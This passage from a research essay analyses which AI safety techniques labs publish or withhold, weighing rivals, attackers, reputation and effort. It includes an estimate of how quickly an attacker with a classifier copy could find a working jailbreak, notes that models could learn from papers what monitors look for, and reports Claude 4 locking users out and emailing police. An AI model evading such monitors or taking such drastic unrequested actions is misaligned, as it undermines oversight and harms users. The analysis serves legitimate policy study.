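Taking the lowest dependence score is only one way to combine the criteria, and researchers who build national indices have compared many others. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 methods to ten invented countries. Country A scores 0.68, 0.60, 1, 1 and 1 on five measures of wellbeing, and country B scores 0.87, 0.84, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.65. A has the higher average (0.86 against 0.83), but B has the higher minimum (0.65 against 0.60).

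Sparse autoencoders and constitutional classifiers swap places in the same way when all six scores count:

| Rule | Sparse autoencoders | Constitutional classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the six scores | 14 | 13 |
| Weakest link (the lowest score) | 1 | 2 |
| Thresholds: at least 2 for weights, data and rival advantage, and at least 1 for scale and infrastructure | Pass | Pass |

Adding up scores lets a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another. That is wrong for dependence, because free data don't help a team that can't open the model. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues mention a similar rule in farming, Liebig's law of the minimum, under which the scarcest nutrient limits how much a crop grows.

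Scoring a technique by its weakest link avoids this mistake but loses a lot of information. A technique with one serious obstacle gets the same score as a technique with four, and a single careless rating can decide the result. One remedy is to calculate both an ordinary average and a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one low score reduces it sharply. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which ranks organisations on how efficiently they use AI, treats a large gap between the two as a sign of a weak spot behind a good average. On the four dependence scores, both techniques average 2. The geometric mean is also 2 for constitutional classifiers but 1.86 for sparse autoencoders, because of their cost.

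Thresholds can reflect which obstacles outsiders can remove. Those in the table are stricter for weights than for scale because a grant can pay for computing but not for access to a closed model. The thresholds therefore suit a funder looking for projects to support, while the weakest link suits a lab that wants to know whether outsiders can use a technique without help. Of the eight techniques, only sparse autoencoders meet the thresholds but would fail if the pass mark were 2 on every dependence score.

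### Scoring each layer

Deliberative alignment scores 1 for "usable elsewhere" as a whole, but its layers differ a great deal.

| Layer of deliberative alignment | Usable elsewhere | Cheap to give away |
|---|---|---|
| Idea: teach a model safety policies and train it to reason about them | 3 | 2 |
| Recipe: the training stages and filters | 2 | 2 |
| Artefacts: OpenAI's prompts, detailed policies and scoring model | 3 | 1 |
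| Evidence: results on OpenAI's own models | 1 | 3 |

Outsiders such as Wang and colleagues built their own version from the idea alone, but the recipe needed some changes for other kinds of model. *SaRO* (2025) adapts the approach to ordinary chat models, for which the extra computation of long reasoning is unwelcome. It replaces reinforcement learning with a simpler method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and it favours shorter reasoning in the training examples.

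The artefacts would be the most convenient layer for outsiders to receive, but also the most valuable to competitors. The evidence is less useful to both groups, since a table of results gives competitors little and outsiders can't repeat the tests without OpenAI's models. OpenAI could therefore share the idea and the results freely even if it had good reasons to keep the scoring model private.

Sharing one layer can also make up for a low score on another. Anyone who downloads autoencoders already trained on a model does not have to train their own, so the score for scale rises from 1 to 3 for people who study that model. A gap in the recipe can still cause trouble. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested Alibaba's published set, whose developers had filtered out unusually large activations. The limit they had used was unknown, so the paper had to try three.

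A technique's recipe can also depend on model scale, even if the underlying idea doesn't. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a relative of inoculation prompting that the researchers had tuned on a 120-billion-parameter model. With the same settings, it didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family and had mixed results on one with 550 billion. A lab's published settings may therefore be less useful to outsiders than they seem.

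### Disagreement between raters

People often disagree when they apply a rubric, even one they use at work. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) asked 196 users of CVSS, a standard scoring system for security flaws, to rate some common flaws. Their answers differed on several of the system's measures. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68 per cent changed their severity rating for a flaw. The inconsistency came more from unclear measures than from the raters' level of experience, so improving the anchors would probably help more than finding more senior raters.

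Small disagreements between raters can change which group a technique belongs to. Each of the four techniques in the "usable and cheap" group has a lowest dependence score of 2, and would leave the group if a rater lowered that score by one point. Raters could also disagree about RLHF's score for rival advantage. Christiano thought imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, so he might have given RLHF a 2, while his critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and would probably have given it a 0.

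Alaga and colleagues suggest a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons, and then grade again. Publishing the range of scores as well as the average would help, because if half the raters give a technique 1 and the rest give it 3, an experiment would be more useful than a compromise score.

### Change over time

Scores also go out of date. RLHF has moved from 1 to 3 for "cheap to give away" since 2022 because competitors caught up. Scores for constitutional classifiers have fallen. Cunningham and colleagues report that the 2026 version flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, while Sharma and colleagues had reported 0.38 per cent extra refusals for the earlier one. The new version is also far cheaper to run, so a competitor would save money and annoy fewer customers by copying it. Its design therefore probably scores 1 for rival advantage, down from 2 for the original.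 It also reads the guarded model's activations, which lowers the score for weights from 2 to 0 for a company that builds on another lab's API.

The evidence for a technique can also weaken after its release. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts, such as one telling the model that it writes insecure code, could still bring out wider misbehaviour after inoculation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide such misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers an improved version that replaces the wording of the request with newly trained tokens. On one coding task, however, the amount of unwanted behaviour varied more than threefold among four tokens trained in the same way. These findings don't make inoculation prompting harder to share, but a developer that adopted it in 2025 and didn't follow later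 research would trust it too much.

### A lab's interest in its own scores

A lab that scores its own work has a motive to make it look inseparable. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that frontier labs, whatever their stated missions, are private companies that want to beat their competitors. A low score on either half of the rubric gives a lab an excuse not to share a technique, either because outsiders couldn't use it or because rivals would gain too much from it.

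A lab might claim that a safety technique works only with its proprietary data or systems, or that publishing the technique would help competitors. Outsiders can test the first claim by trying the technique on an open-weight model. The second is harder to check, but a lab that makes it should be able to point to a measured capability gain or a cost saving. A lab that makes both claims about the same technique should also say which competitors already have the necessary data or systems. If none do, the claims contradict each other, because competitors can't benefit from a technique they can't use.

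Labs may also exaggerate in the other direction, by releasing something trivial and presenting it as a major contribution. Written reasons make both kinds of exaggeration easier to challenge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25 per cent for sharing information with peers and governments, and explained that a higher score would require details of what it would share and when, which is specific enough for the company to answer. Alaga and colleagues propose an audit by a third party with access to documents and staff for claims that rest on confidential facts.

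### Predictions

If labs want others to adopt safety techniques but don't want to help competitors commercially, the scores lead to six predictions:

1. Labs should release every layer of automated auditing tools, chain-of-thought monitoring methods and inoculation prompting, including code. They should do nearly the same for the 2025 constitutional classifiers, apart from details that would help attackers.
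2. They should publish the ideas and recipes of sparse autoencoders and deliberative alignment. Few outsiders should use either method on a large scale unless a developer also releases trained artefacts.
3. They should have held back the recipe and data for RLHF in 2022 and process supervision in 2023, and become more open once competitors had equivalents.
4. For any technique, they should share the idea most readily and the artefacts least readily. Reward models and raw reasoning from closed models should be among the last things they release.
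5. Anthropic should have disclosed less about the 2026 redesign of its classifiers than about the original.
6. Labs with open-weight models should release more artefacts than labs with closed ones, because publishing a tool fitted to an open model reveals little that the model itself doesn't.

The third and fifth predictions are the riskiest, because a lab that published all its safety research would contradict both. The fourth is the safest, since companies in most industries share their ideas more freely than their tools. All eight techniques are known because somebody described them publicly, so a fair test has to cover which layers each lab released and when, not just whether it published a paper.

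## Whether the criteria predict what labs share

If labs hold back whatever would improve a competitor's product, most of their published safety research should cover tools for inspecting models, and little should cover ways of training them. Two large counts of papers provide a rough check of this, and the release records of the eight techniques provide a closer one.

### Counts of published papers

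Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found a different pattern. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the category that fit it best.

| Category | Papers | Share | How it could make products more useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Models become much more helpful |
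| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Indirectly, by helping researchers design better models |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | 13% | Customers can use models for higher-stakes work |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Methods for testing a model may also show how to improve it |
| Seven other categories | 11 | 14% | Varies |

The largest category includes RLHF and is among the most valuable commercially, so a simple rule that labs hide useful work would have failed.

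But the count can't settle whether the criteria predict what labs share, because it leaves out unpublished research. Suppose a lab finishes 100 projects on human feedback and publishes 31, and finishes 20 on interpretability and publishes 19. Human feedback would lead the count, even though the lab published 31 per cent of that work and 95 per cent of its interpretability work. Delaney and colleagues call the missing research a potentially significant limitation. They suggest that companies may keep work private to avoid helping competitors or foreign governments, or to avoid the effort of writing a paper.

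A reason to do research is also different from a reason to share it. Delaney and colleagues considered how reputation, regulation and usefulness encourage companies to work on each category. A technique's usefulness can raise or lower the number of papers about it, because a company puts more researchers on a useful technique but has more to lose by publishing their results. In the invented example, the lab does five times as many projects on human feedback as on interpretability and publishes a third as large a share of them, but still publishes more papers on human feedback.

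The category is also broad enough to include debate, in which two models argue and a person picks the winner. Delaney and colleagues think debate is too undeveloped to help current products, so a paper about it gives competitors much less than a paper about RLHF does.

Their comments on publication fit the rubric better than their totals do. They consider interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, and sparse autoencoders scored 3 for rival advantage, the best possible score. They expect companies to keep more of their robustness research private because it could teach attackers how to defeat a model's defences. Anthropic gave that reason for withholding some details of its classifiers.

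In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined a larger set of 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. With credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions, safety made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. These shares don't suggest a general policy of secrecy about safety, although this count also excludes the companies' unpublished work.

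Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that institutions published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They mention competition and the lab's growing responsibility for Google's Gemini products as possible causes. The fall is in generative AI research of all kinds, so it doesn't show that Google DeepMind published less about safety.

Work that depends on private data was scarce. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Companies have the usage logs that researchers would need to study many of these problems, but the logs could also be used as evidence in lawsuits. This exposure problem seems to limit sharing even where a competitor would learn little about building a better model.

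Papers on filters were even scarcer. Strauss and colleagues found only four on moderation and filtering in their whole collection, although companies use both widely. Under the rubric, a company would lose little by sharing the 2025 constitutional classifiers, a type of filter, so we would expect more papers than that.

Counts like these also weight all papers equally. The main InstructGPT paper, one of the most influential descriptions of RLHF, seems to be missing from Strauss and colleagues' data despite its 13,000 citations, but its absence barely changes the totals.

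### What labs released for each technique

The table below shows which layers labs shared and which they kept in individual releases. It covers only the recipe and the artefacts because the lab published the idea and some evidence in every case. Sparse autoencoders have two rows because Anthropic studied a closed model and Google DeepMind studied open-weight ones.

| Technique and release | Recipe | Code | Data | Trained weights |
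|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing tools: Petri (Anthropic, October 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes, 111 test instructions | None needed |
| Sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet (Anthropic, May 2024) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sparse autoencoders: Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind, July 2024) | Yes | A tutorial | No | Yes |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring: a monitorability test (Google DeepMind, October 2025) | Yes | Yes, a prompt | None needed | None needed |
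| Constitutional classifiers (Anthropic, January 2025) | Most of it | No | Only the rules for chemical weapons | No |
| Deliberative alignment (OpenAI, December 2024) | Yes, in outline | No | No | No |
| Inoculation prompting (Wichers and colleagues, October 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| RLHF: InstructGPT (OpenAI, early 2022) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Process supervision (OpenAI, May 2023) | Yes | For grading answers | Yes, 800,000 step labels | No |

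The labs chose licences that let competitors use the material. OpenAI's step labels and Petri both carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice. Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope autoencoders under a Creative Commons licence that requires little more than credit. A lab worried about rivals could have chosen a licence that forbids commercial use but still lets universities use the material.

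OpenAI's June 2024 work on sparse autoencoders is a useful comparison because the lab applied the same method to an open and a closed model. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4 and others on GPT-2, an older model whose weights are public. It released the code and the GPT-2 autoencoders, but for GPT-4 it offered only a website for browsing what the entries respond to.

### Hits and misses

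The table compares these records with what the rubric predicted for each technique.

| Technique | Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing tools | Every layer shared | Anthropic shared every layer | Hit |
| Sparse autoencoders | Idea and recipe shared; artefacts mainly for open models | As predicted at all three labs | Hit |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Method shared in full; raw reasoning of closed models withheld | As predicted | Hit |
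| Constitutional classifiers | Nearly everything shared, including code | Anthropic shared most of the recipe but no code or classifiers | Half |
| Deliberative alignment | Idea and recipe shared | OpenAI shared both and kept the artefacts | Hit |
| Inoculation prompting | Every layer shared | Wichers and colleagues shared every layer | Hit |
| RLHF | Recipe and data withheld | OpenAI shared the recipe and kept the data | Half |
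| Process supervision | Recipe and data withheld | OpenAI shared both | Miss |

That makes five hits, two half-hits and one miss. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least five out of eight right 36 per cent of the time, so five hits are weak evidence. If the two half-hits counted as hits, the chance of doing as well by luck would be about 4 per cent, so the result depends heavily on how those two cases are scored.

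The half mark for constitutional classifiers is especially debatable. The prediction allowed for Anthropic withholding details that would help attackers, and attackers with a copy of the trained classifier could privately test attacks on it until one worked. Withholding the training code is harder to justify this way, since Anthropic described most of the training process.

A cruder rule predicts what labs share better than the rubric does. Under this rule, labs publish the recipe for every technique but keep the data and trained models that come from their closed products. It is right about seven of the eight techniques and wrong only about process supervision, where OpenAI released labels for solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written. The comparison is a little unfair because the rule was drawn from the same eight cases it explains, but a rubric with six criteria ought to do better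 than a rule that needs no scores.

The rubric predicts secrecy poorly. By its criteria, only RLHF and process supervision would give away a competitive advantage if shared, yet OpenAI published its methods for both. The InstructGPT paper includes training settings and the instructions given to contractors. In April 2022 Anthropic released more than 160,000 comparisons from its own RLHF work under the MIT licence, so at least one lab shared data too. Either labs cared less about helping rivals than the rubric assumes, or, months before ChatGPT, they didn't yet know how valuable RLHF would be.

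Not knowing a technique's value is a less convincing explanation for why OpenAI shared its process supervision labels. By May 2023 the company knew from its own results that the method improved mathematical reasoning, and it released the labels anyway, saying it hoped to encourage related research.

The rubric also predicted that Anthropic would disclose less about the 2026 redesign of its classifiers, because the new design would save a competitor so much money. There is no clear sign that it did. Cunningham and colleagues explained how the probe and the classifier work together, how much traffic the probe passes on and how much computation the design saves. A competitor with its own model could build something similar from that account.

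The safer predictions were largely accurate. Labs shared ideas more readily than artefacts, and released more artefacts for open-weight models than for closed ones. For example, in *Qwen-Scope*, Alibaba released autoencoders for seven models that anyone could already download.

### What eight cases can show

All eight techniques are public, so the sample can't include a method that a lab thought too valuable to mention. If labs had hidden 20 techniques with low scores for rival advantage, the rubric would be a good predictor, but this test wouldn't show it. Eight cases are also too few to measure accuracy. With five hits out of eight, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 24 to 91 per cent.

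Hindsight could also bias the scores, because anyone who scores RLHF today knows that OpenAI published it and that ChatGPT succeeded. The cases also aren't independent. Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the releases, so one company's general attitude to openness could produce several hits or misses at once.

A lab could run a much better test on its own work by listing every safety project it finished in a year, including the unpublished ones, and giving outside raters a short description of each that doesn't say whether it was published. If the rubric works, the lab should have published a larger share of the projects that the raters thought it could share with little loss than of the others. The raters would have to keep the descriptions confidential, but the lab could publish the totals without naming any secret project.

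### Google DeepMind's publication rules

A company's publishing rules reveal something about its intentions even when its unpublished work stays hidden. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the report was based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to excerpts on Slashdot, a technology news site, the rules include a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

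One researcher compared this with Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

An embargo reduces rival advantage without keeping a technique secret permanently. In the formula used earlier, it shortens *T*, the time by which publication speeds up a competitor. If a competitor would have needed 12 months to find a method alone, a six-month embargo halves the advantage. If it would have needed four months, the embargo removes the advantage. The same embargo protects a lab better when research is moving faster. At double the pace, the competitor that needed 12 months would need only six, so a six-month embargo would remove its whole advantage.

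Universities and smaller developers also have to wait six months. That drawback may be worth accepting for a paper on a new training method, but possibly not for one on a fault in models that people are already using.

The reported rule concerns "strategic" work on generative AI, and it isn't clear how often that includes safety research. After the report, Google DeepMind still published its test for monitorable reasoning and the second set of Gemma Scope autoencoders. Both are inspection tools, which the rubric predicts a lab will release even under a strict policy, so the embargo fits the rubric. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays claims that the lab also held back work showing weaknesses in its own models and in OpenAI's. The rubric doesn't explain withholding that work, because a finding that Google's model performs badly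 would do little to help a competitor build a better one.

### Private exchanges between labs

Labs also share some material only with one another. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded nonprofit. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that its members are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange certain information (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

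The agreement covers three subjects, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes:

- flaws in a model that someone could exploit, including jailbreaks
- people or groups trying to break into a model or tamper with it
- abilities that could lead to harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon

Most of this material does little for a competitor's business. If Google tells Meta about a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, Meta can fix its own model, but the model's answers to ordinary customers don't improve. Publishing the same trick would help attackers. Private exchange suits information that gives rivals little commercial advantage but would be dangerous if made public. The rubric can't identify such information because none of its criteria covers misuse by the public.

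Information about a model's dangerous abilities is more commercially sensitive. A company that warns its competitors about a new ability in cyberattacks also tells them how far its next model has advanced. The members' agreement covers this subject anyway, but it is voluntary and each company can decide what to pass on.

The subjects don't include training methods such as RLHF or deliberative alignment, which fits the rubric. But they also leave out sparse autoencoders, which are among the techniques labs lose least by sharing. Labs already publish work on sparse autoencoders, so they probably don't need a confidential channel to discuss them.

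By February 2026 the members had used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols, and to develop guidance and test data for requests that could have a harmless or harmful purpose, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum plans to try the exchange with frontier companies that aren't members. Its update gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether each member contributes or a few supply most of the material.

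OpenAI and Anthropic went further in one respect in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Both companies switched off some of the outer safeguards on their models for the tests and published their findings in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Some of the results favoured the other company's models. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most of its simulations, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed their developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. On questions designed to elicit made-up facts, the Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's models refused less often and made more mistakes.

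This exchange needed only the lowest level of access, text in and text out, and neither company handed over weights, training data or a training method. In the rubric's terms, the tests were easy to use elsewhere and gave away little to the other company. They also provided evidence that a lab can't produce alone, because it comes from people with no reason to go easy on its models.

A lab can separate safety from competition through its terms of access. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to the Claude models, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations and benchmarking.

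### Cooperation in 2026

In September 2026 the cooperation widened to include Google. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an exemption from competition law (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before Amodei publicly called for labs to coordinate on testing and auditing.

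The main project is a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. They originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration. Nobody has yet explained how the body would enforce its standards.

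The White House accord also focuses on checking. The six companies that signed it on 29 September agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team make sure the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all this. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text at length, including the statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". A company could therefore keep every commitment in the accord without telling a competitor anything about how it trains a model.

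The accord is voluntary, and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. The accord originally had no deadlines, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

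A bill from senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff has a similarly narrow scope. It would let AI companies share information, without breaking competition law, about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. These subjects overlap with the Forum's list and concern dangers more than methods for dealing with them.

Like Bucknall and colleagues' earlier ratings, the rubric predicts that rivals will agree on standards and audits first, because these reveal little that competitors could use. But agreement on standards and audits is weak support for the rubric, because public pressure for oversight would also lead companies to offer them, whatever the companies thought about separability. An agreement to exchange a training method that competitors lack would be a stronger test, but neither the accord nor the reported plan for the standards body includes such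 an exchange.

### Whether sharing has narrowed

If concern about helping rivals influences what labs share, we would expect labs to have become more secretive about techniques that improve products as AI became a bigger business, while remaining open about inspection tools. Comparing earlier and later releases of similar work is a rough way to check this.

| Kind of work | Earlier release | Later release | Change |
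|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (OpenAI) | 2020: a summarising model, its reward model and about 65,000 human comparisons | 2022: InstructGPT's recipe without its data or weights | Narrower |
| Training models to reason (OpenAI) | 2023: 800,000 step labels | 2024: deliberative alignment without its data | Narrower |
| Sparse autoencoders (Google DeepMind) | 2024: more than 400 for the Gemma 2 models | 2025: autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models | Wider |
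| Interpretability (Anthropic) | 2024: a method and results for a Claude model, without code | 2025: circuit-tracing code for open-weight models | Wider |
| Auditing (Anthropic) | 2022: test questions that a model had written | 2025: Petri, a complete auditing tool | Wider |
| Filters (Anthropic) | 2025: most of the recipe for constitutional classifiers | 2026: a detailed account of the cheaper design | Little change |

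Labs became more secretive about two kinds of work, both training methods with a clear benefit for customers, and more open about three, all for inspecting models. This pattern supports the rubric better than the eight-case test does because it compares each lab with its own earlier conduct, so a company that has always been secretive doesn't distort the result.

Disclosure narrowed most clearly for RLHF. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which followed the 2020 and 2022 releases in March 2023, disclosed nothing about the model's size, training data or training method beyond a general outline. OpenAI cited the "competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. The report appeared four months after ChatGPT, but the narrowing began earlier. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020, and it withheld InstructGPT's data and weights before anyone knew how popular a chatbot would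 be.

The pairs aren't perfectly matched. A summarising model is much narrower than a general assistant, so releasing one in 2020 gave away less than releasing InstructGPT's weights would have. Step labels for mathematics problems reveal less about a company's products than internal safety policies do. Some of the apparent narrowing may therefore come from a change in what the labs were building. The fall in the Foundation Model Transparency Index between 2024 and 2025 suggests that companies became more secretive in general, but that index mostly covers facts about models rather than safety techniques.

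Labs also partly reversed their secrecy about reasoning models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1, which shows its full reasoning. In August OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, both of which it had trained using deliberative alignment. These models also show their raw reasoning. In October OpenAI released versions of them that apply whatever safety policy a user supplies. The Apache 2.0 licence on OpenAI's models and the MIT licence on DeepSeek-R1 both allow commercial use.

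The rubric predicts this kind of reversal, because a lab loses little by sharing a technique once competitors have an equivalent. But OpenAI withheld the training data and scoring model for deliberative alignment, and it hasn't released the data behind InstructGPT, although every established lab has long had its own.

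## Other explanations of what labs share and withhold

Anthropic may have released Petri because the tool gives competitors little, as the rubric assumes, but it may also have wanted the publicity. Either motive would explain the release, so the release isn't evidence for one over the other. A better test is a finding that gives competitors little but makes the lab look bad. The lab should publish such a finding if separability decides what labs share, and withhold it if labs mainly want to avoid embarrassment.

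### Reputation and recruiting

An impressive paper attracts researchers, customers and journalists, even if it also helps competitors. Researchers also want to publish because papers show future employers what they can do. A lab that banned publication would probably have to pay its staff more or lose some of them. This could explain the releases the rubric got wrong, since InstructGPT and the step labels for process supervision both made OpenAI look like a leader in the field.

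Amodei offers some evidence that reputation matters. He says that customers and the media, as well as recruits, sometimes press other companies to match Anthropic's practices. But he is describing the success of his own strategy, and responsible practices don't always involve publishing. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, a lab may sometimes publish a technique at the expense of its own business because it wants other models to be safer.

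Reputation is hard to test as an explanation because it fits almost any release. A lab can get credit for a paper while withholding the data, and it gets more credit for a free tool as more people use it. Comparing a surprising result with a dull one gives a clearer test. Suppose a lab finishes two projects that are equally useless to competitors, one showing a surprising new behaviour and the other showing that a familiar method doesn't work on a new model. A lab that decides by separability should be equally willing to publish both, while a lab that decides by reputation should favour the surprising one.

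### Embarrassing results

Suppose a lab writes a one-page test and finds that its newest model gives worse medical advice to people who spell badly. Anyone could run the test, and it wouldn't help a competitor build a better model, but publishing the result might drive customers away. The rubric can't explain why Google DeepMind allegedly held back work on weaknesses in its own models, but fear of losing customers would.

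Labs do publish some unflattering results, however. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 reported that the model sometimes locked users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and the police when it had access to a command line, an instruction to take initiative and evidence of serious wrongdoing by the user. Hostile news coverage followed. Anthropic has kept publishing findings of this kind, so embarrassment doesn't always prevent disclosure, but other labs can see from the coverage that disclosure can bring bad publicity.

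The harm is probably greatest for whichever lab publishes first, because readers may assume that models from companies that haven't published don't have the same fault. Labs could reduce this problem by running the same test and publishing their results on the same day.

Outsiders could measure how much embarrassment affects what labs publish if labs registered their safety tests in advance. Medical researchers already do this for drug trials, so others can notice when a trial's results never appear. A test method helps competitors equally whether the lab's model passes or fails. If labs published most of the passes and few of the failures, separability couldn't explain the difference.

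### The work of publishing

Before a lab publishes, its staff have to repeat experiments, tidy the code, remove customers' data and get approval from lawyers, which takes time they could use to make the next model safer. In one earlier example, the researchers who trained OpenAI's models not to scheme cut a section from their paper because they had no time to check it.

Effort and separability predict similar patterns in which layers of a technique labs share. Describing an idea takes a paragraph and describing a recipe takes a paper, but preparing usable code and data may take months. Labs would therefore share ideas more readily than artefacts even if they didn't care about competitors.

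The explanations lead to different predictions about items that are valuable but easy to release. Once a lab has trained a reward model and written a paper about it, uploading the weights takes little extra work, so lack of time is a poor reason to withhold them. If outsiders offered to tidy the code and write the documentation and the lab still refused, the refusal would need an explanation other than lack of time.

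### What current and former staff say

Between late 2023 and mid-2025, an outside researcher asked four current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI how freely their companies published safety research.

| Who | Their account | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent technical employee at Anthropic, late 2023 | The policy was to publish safety research even if it hurt the company commercially, but some work stayed private | Competition mattered, but less than safety |
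| Leading researcher at Anthropic, 2025 | Researchers were generally free to publish, but teams compared a paper's usefulness with the effort of writing it | Effort |
| Former policy researcher at OpenAI, 2025 | Approval had become harder to get, especially for papers that described a problem without a solution | Embarrassment |
| Former technical employee at OpenAI | The Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, could mostly publish what it wanted | Little secrecy at the time |

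The former technical employee added that breakthroughs tend to spread informally, which may help labs in the same city learn from one another. Calvin French-Owen, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished.

These four accounts are thin evidence. The people are anonymous and may not be typical, and none of them worked at Google DeepMind. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in 2024, so that account may be out of date. The former policy researcher was describing policy papers, which may go through different checks from technical ones. None of the accounts identifies a specific safety technique that a lab kept secret.

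The researcher who collected them was confident that labs keep some safety work private, but much less sure why. Lack of time and small results seemed the most likely explanation for most of it. If that is right, the rubric is irrelevant to most unpublished safety work, though it may matter for the few techniques valuable enough to argue about.

### Keeping details from attackers

A lab may withhold part of a safeguard because attackers could use it, even if competitors would gain nothing. Anthropic gave this reason for leaving some details out of its paper on constitutional classifiers. The strength of this reason depends on how the safeguard works.

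Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows how a cipher works when they design it, a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. A good cipher stays secure because its key is a long random number. Knowing the design doesn't help anyone guess the key, and the owner can replace a key that leaks. Publishing the design also lets outsiders look for mistakes. Some AI safeguards still work after they are disclosed for a similar reason. If a lab runs an agent on a computer with no network connection, an attacker who reads about this still can't reach the agent over the internet.

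Other defences work only while attackers don't know what triggers them. A filter that blocks a list of phrases fails once the list is public, because attackers can choose different words. A trained classifier is harder to evade, but it still makes mistakes, and attackers can find them much more easily if they have a copy.

Suppose one attack in 100,000 gets past a classifier, and the lab closes an account after 20 blocked attempts. An attacker would need about 5,000 accounts to find an attack that works. If the attacker had a copy of the classifier and could test 100 attacks a second, the search would take about 17 minutes, and the lab wouldn't know about it.

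A lab can publish a classifier's general design with much less risk than publishing its trained weights or a list of jailbreaks that still work. In ordinary software, someone who finds a flaw often tells the maker privately and publishes the details once it is fixed. This practice is less reliable for language models because blocking one jailbreak may leave similar ones working.

In chain-of-thought monitoring, unusually, the potential attacker is the model itself. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a future model could learn from a published paper what a monitor looks for. A lab can remove such papers from its own training data but can't make other developers do so.

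To find out whether a lab worries more about attackers or competitors, we can check who else receives the details it withholds. A lab that fears attackers can still give its classifier code to a competitor that will keep it secure. A lab that fears competitors would refuse, but it might show the code to a regulator. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange jailbreaks privately, which fits a fear of attackers. If Anthropic also gave the other members its classifier code, that would suggest it left the code out of its paper because it feared attackers.

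### Evidence from other industries

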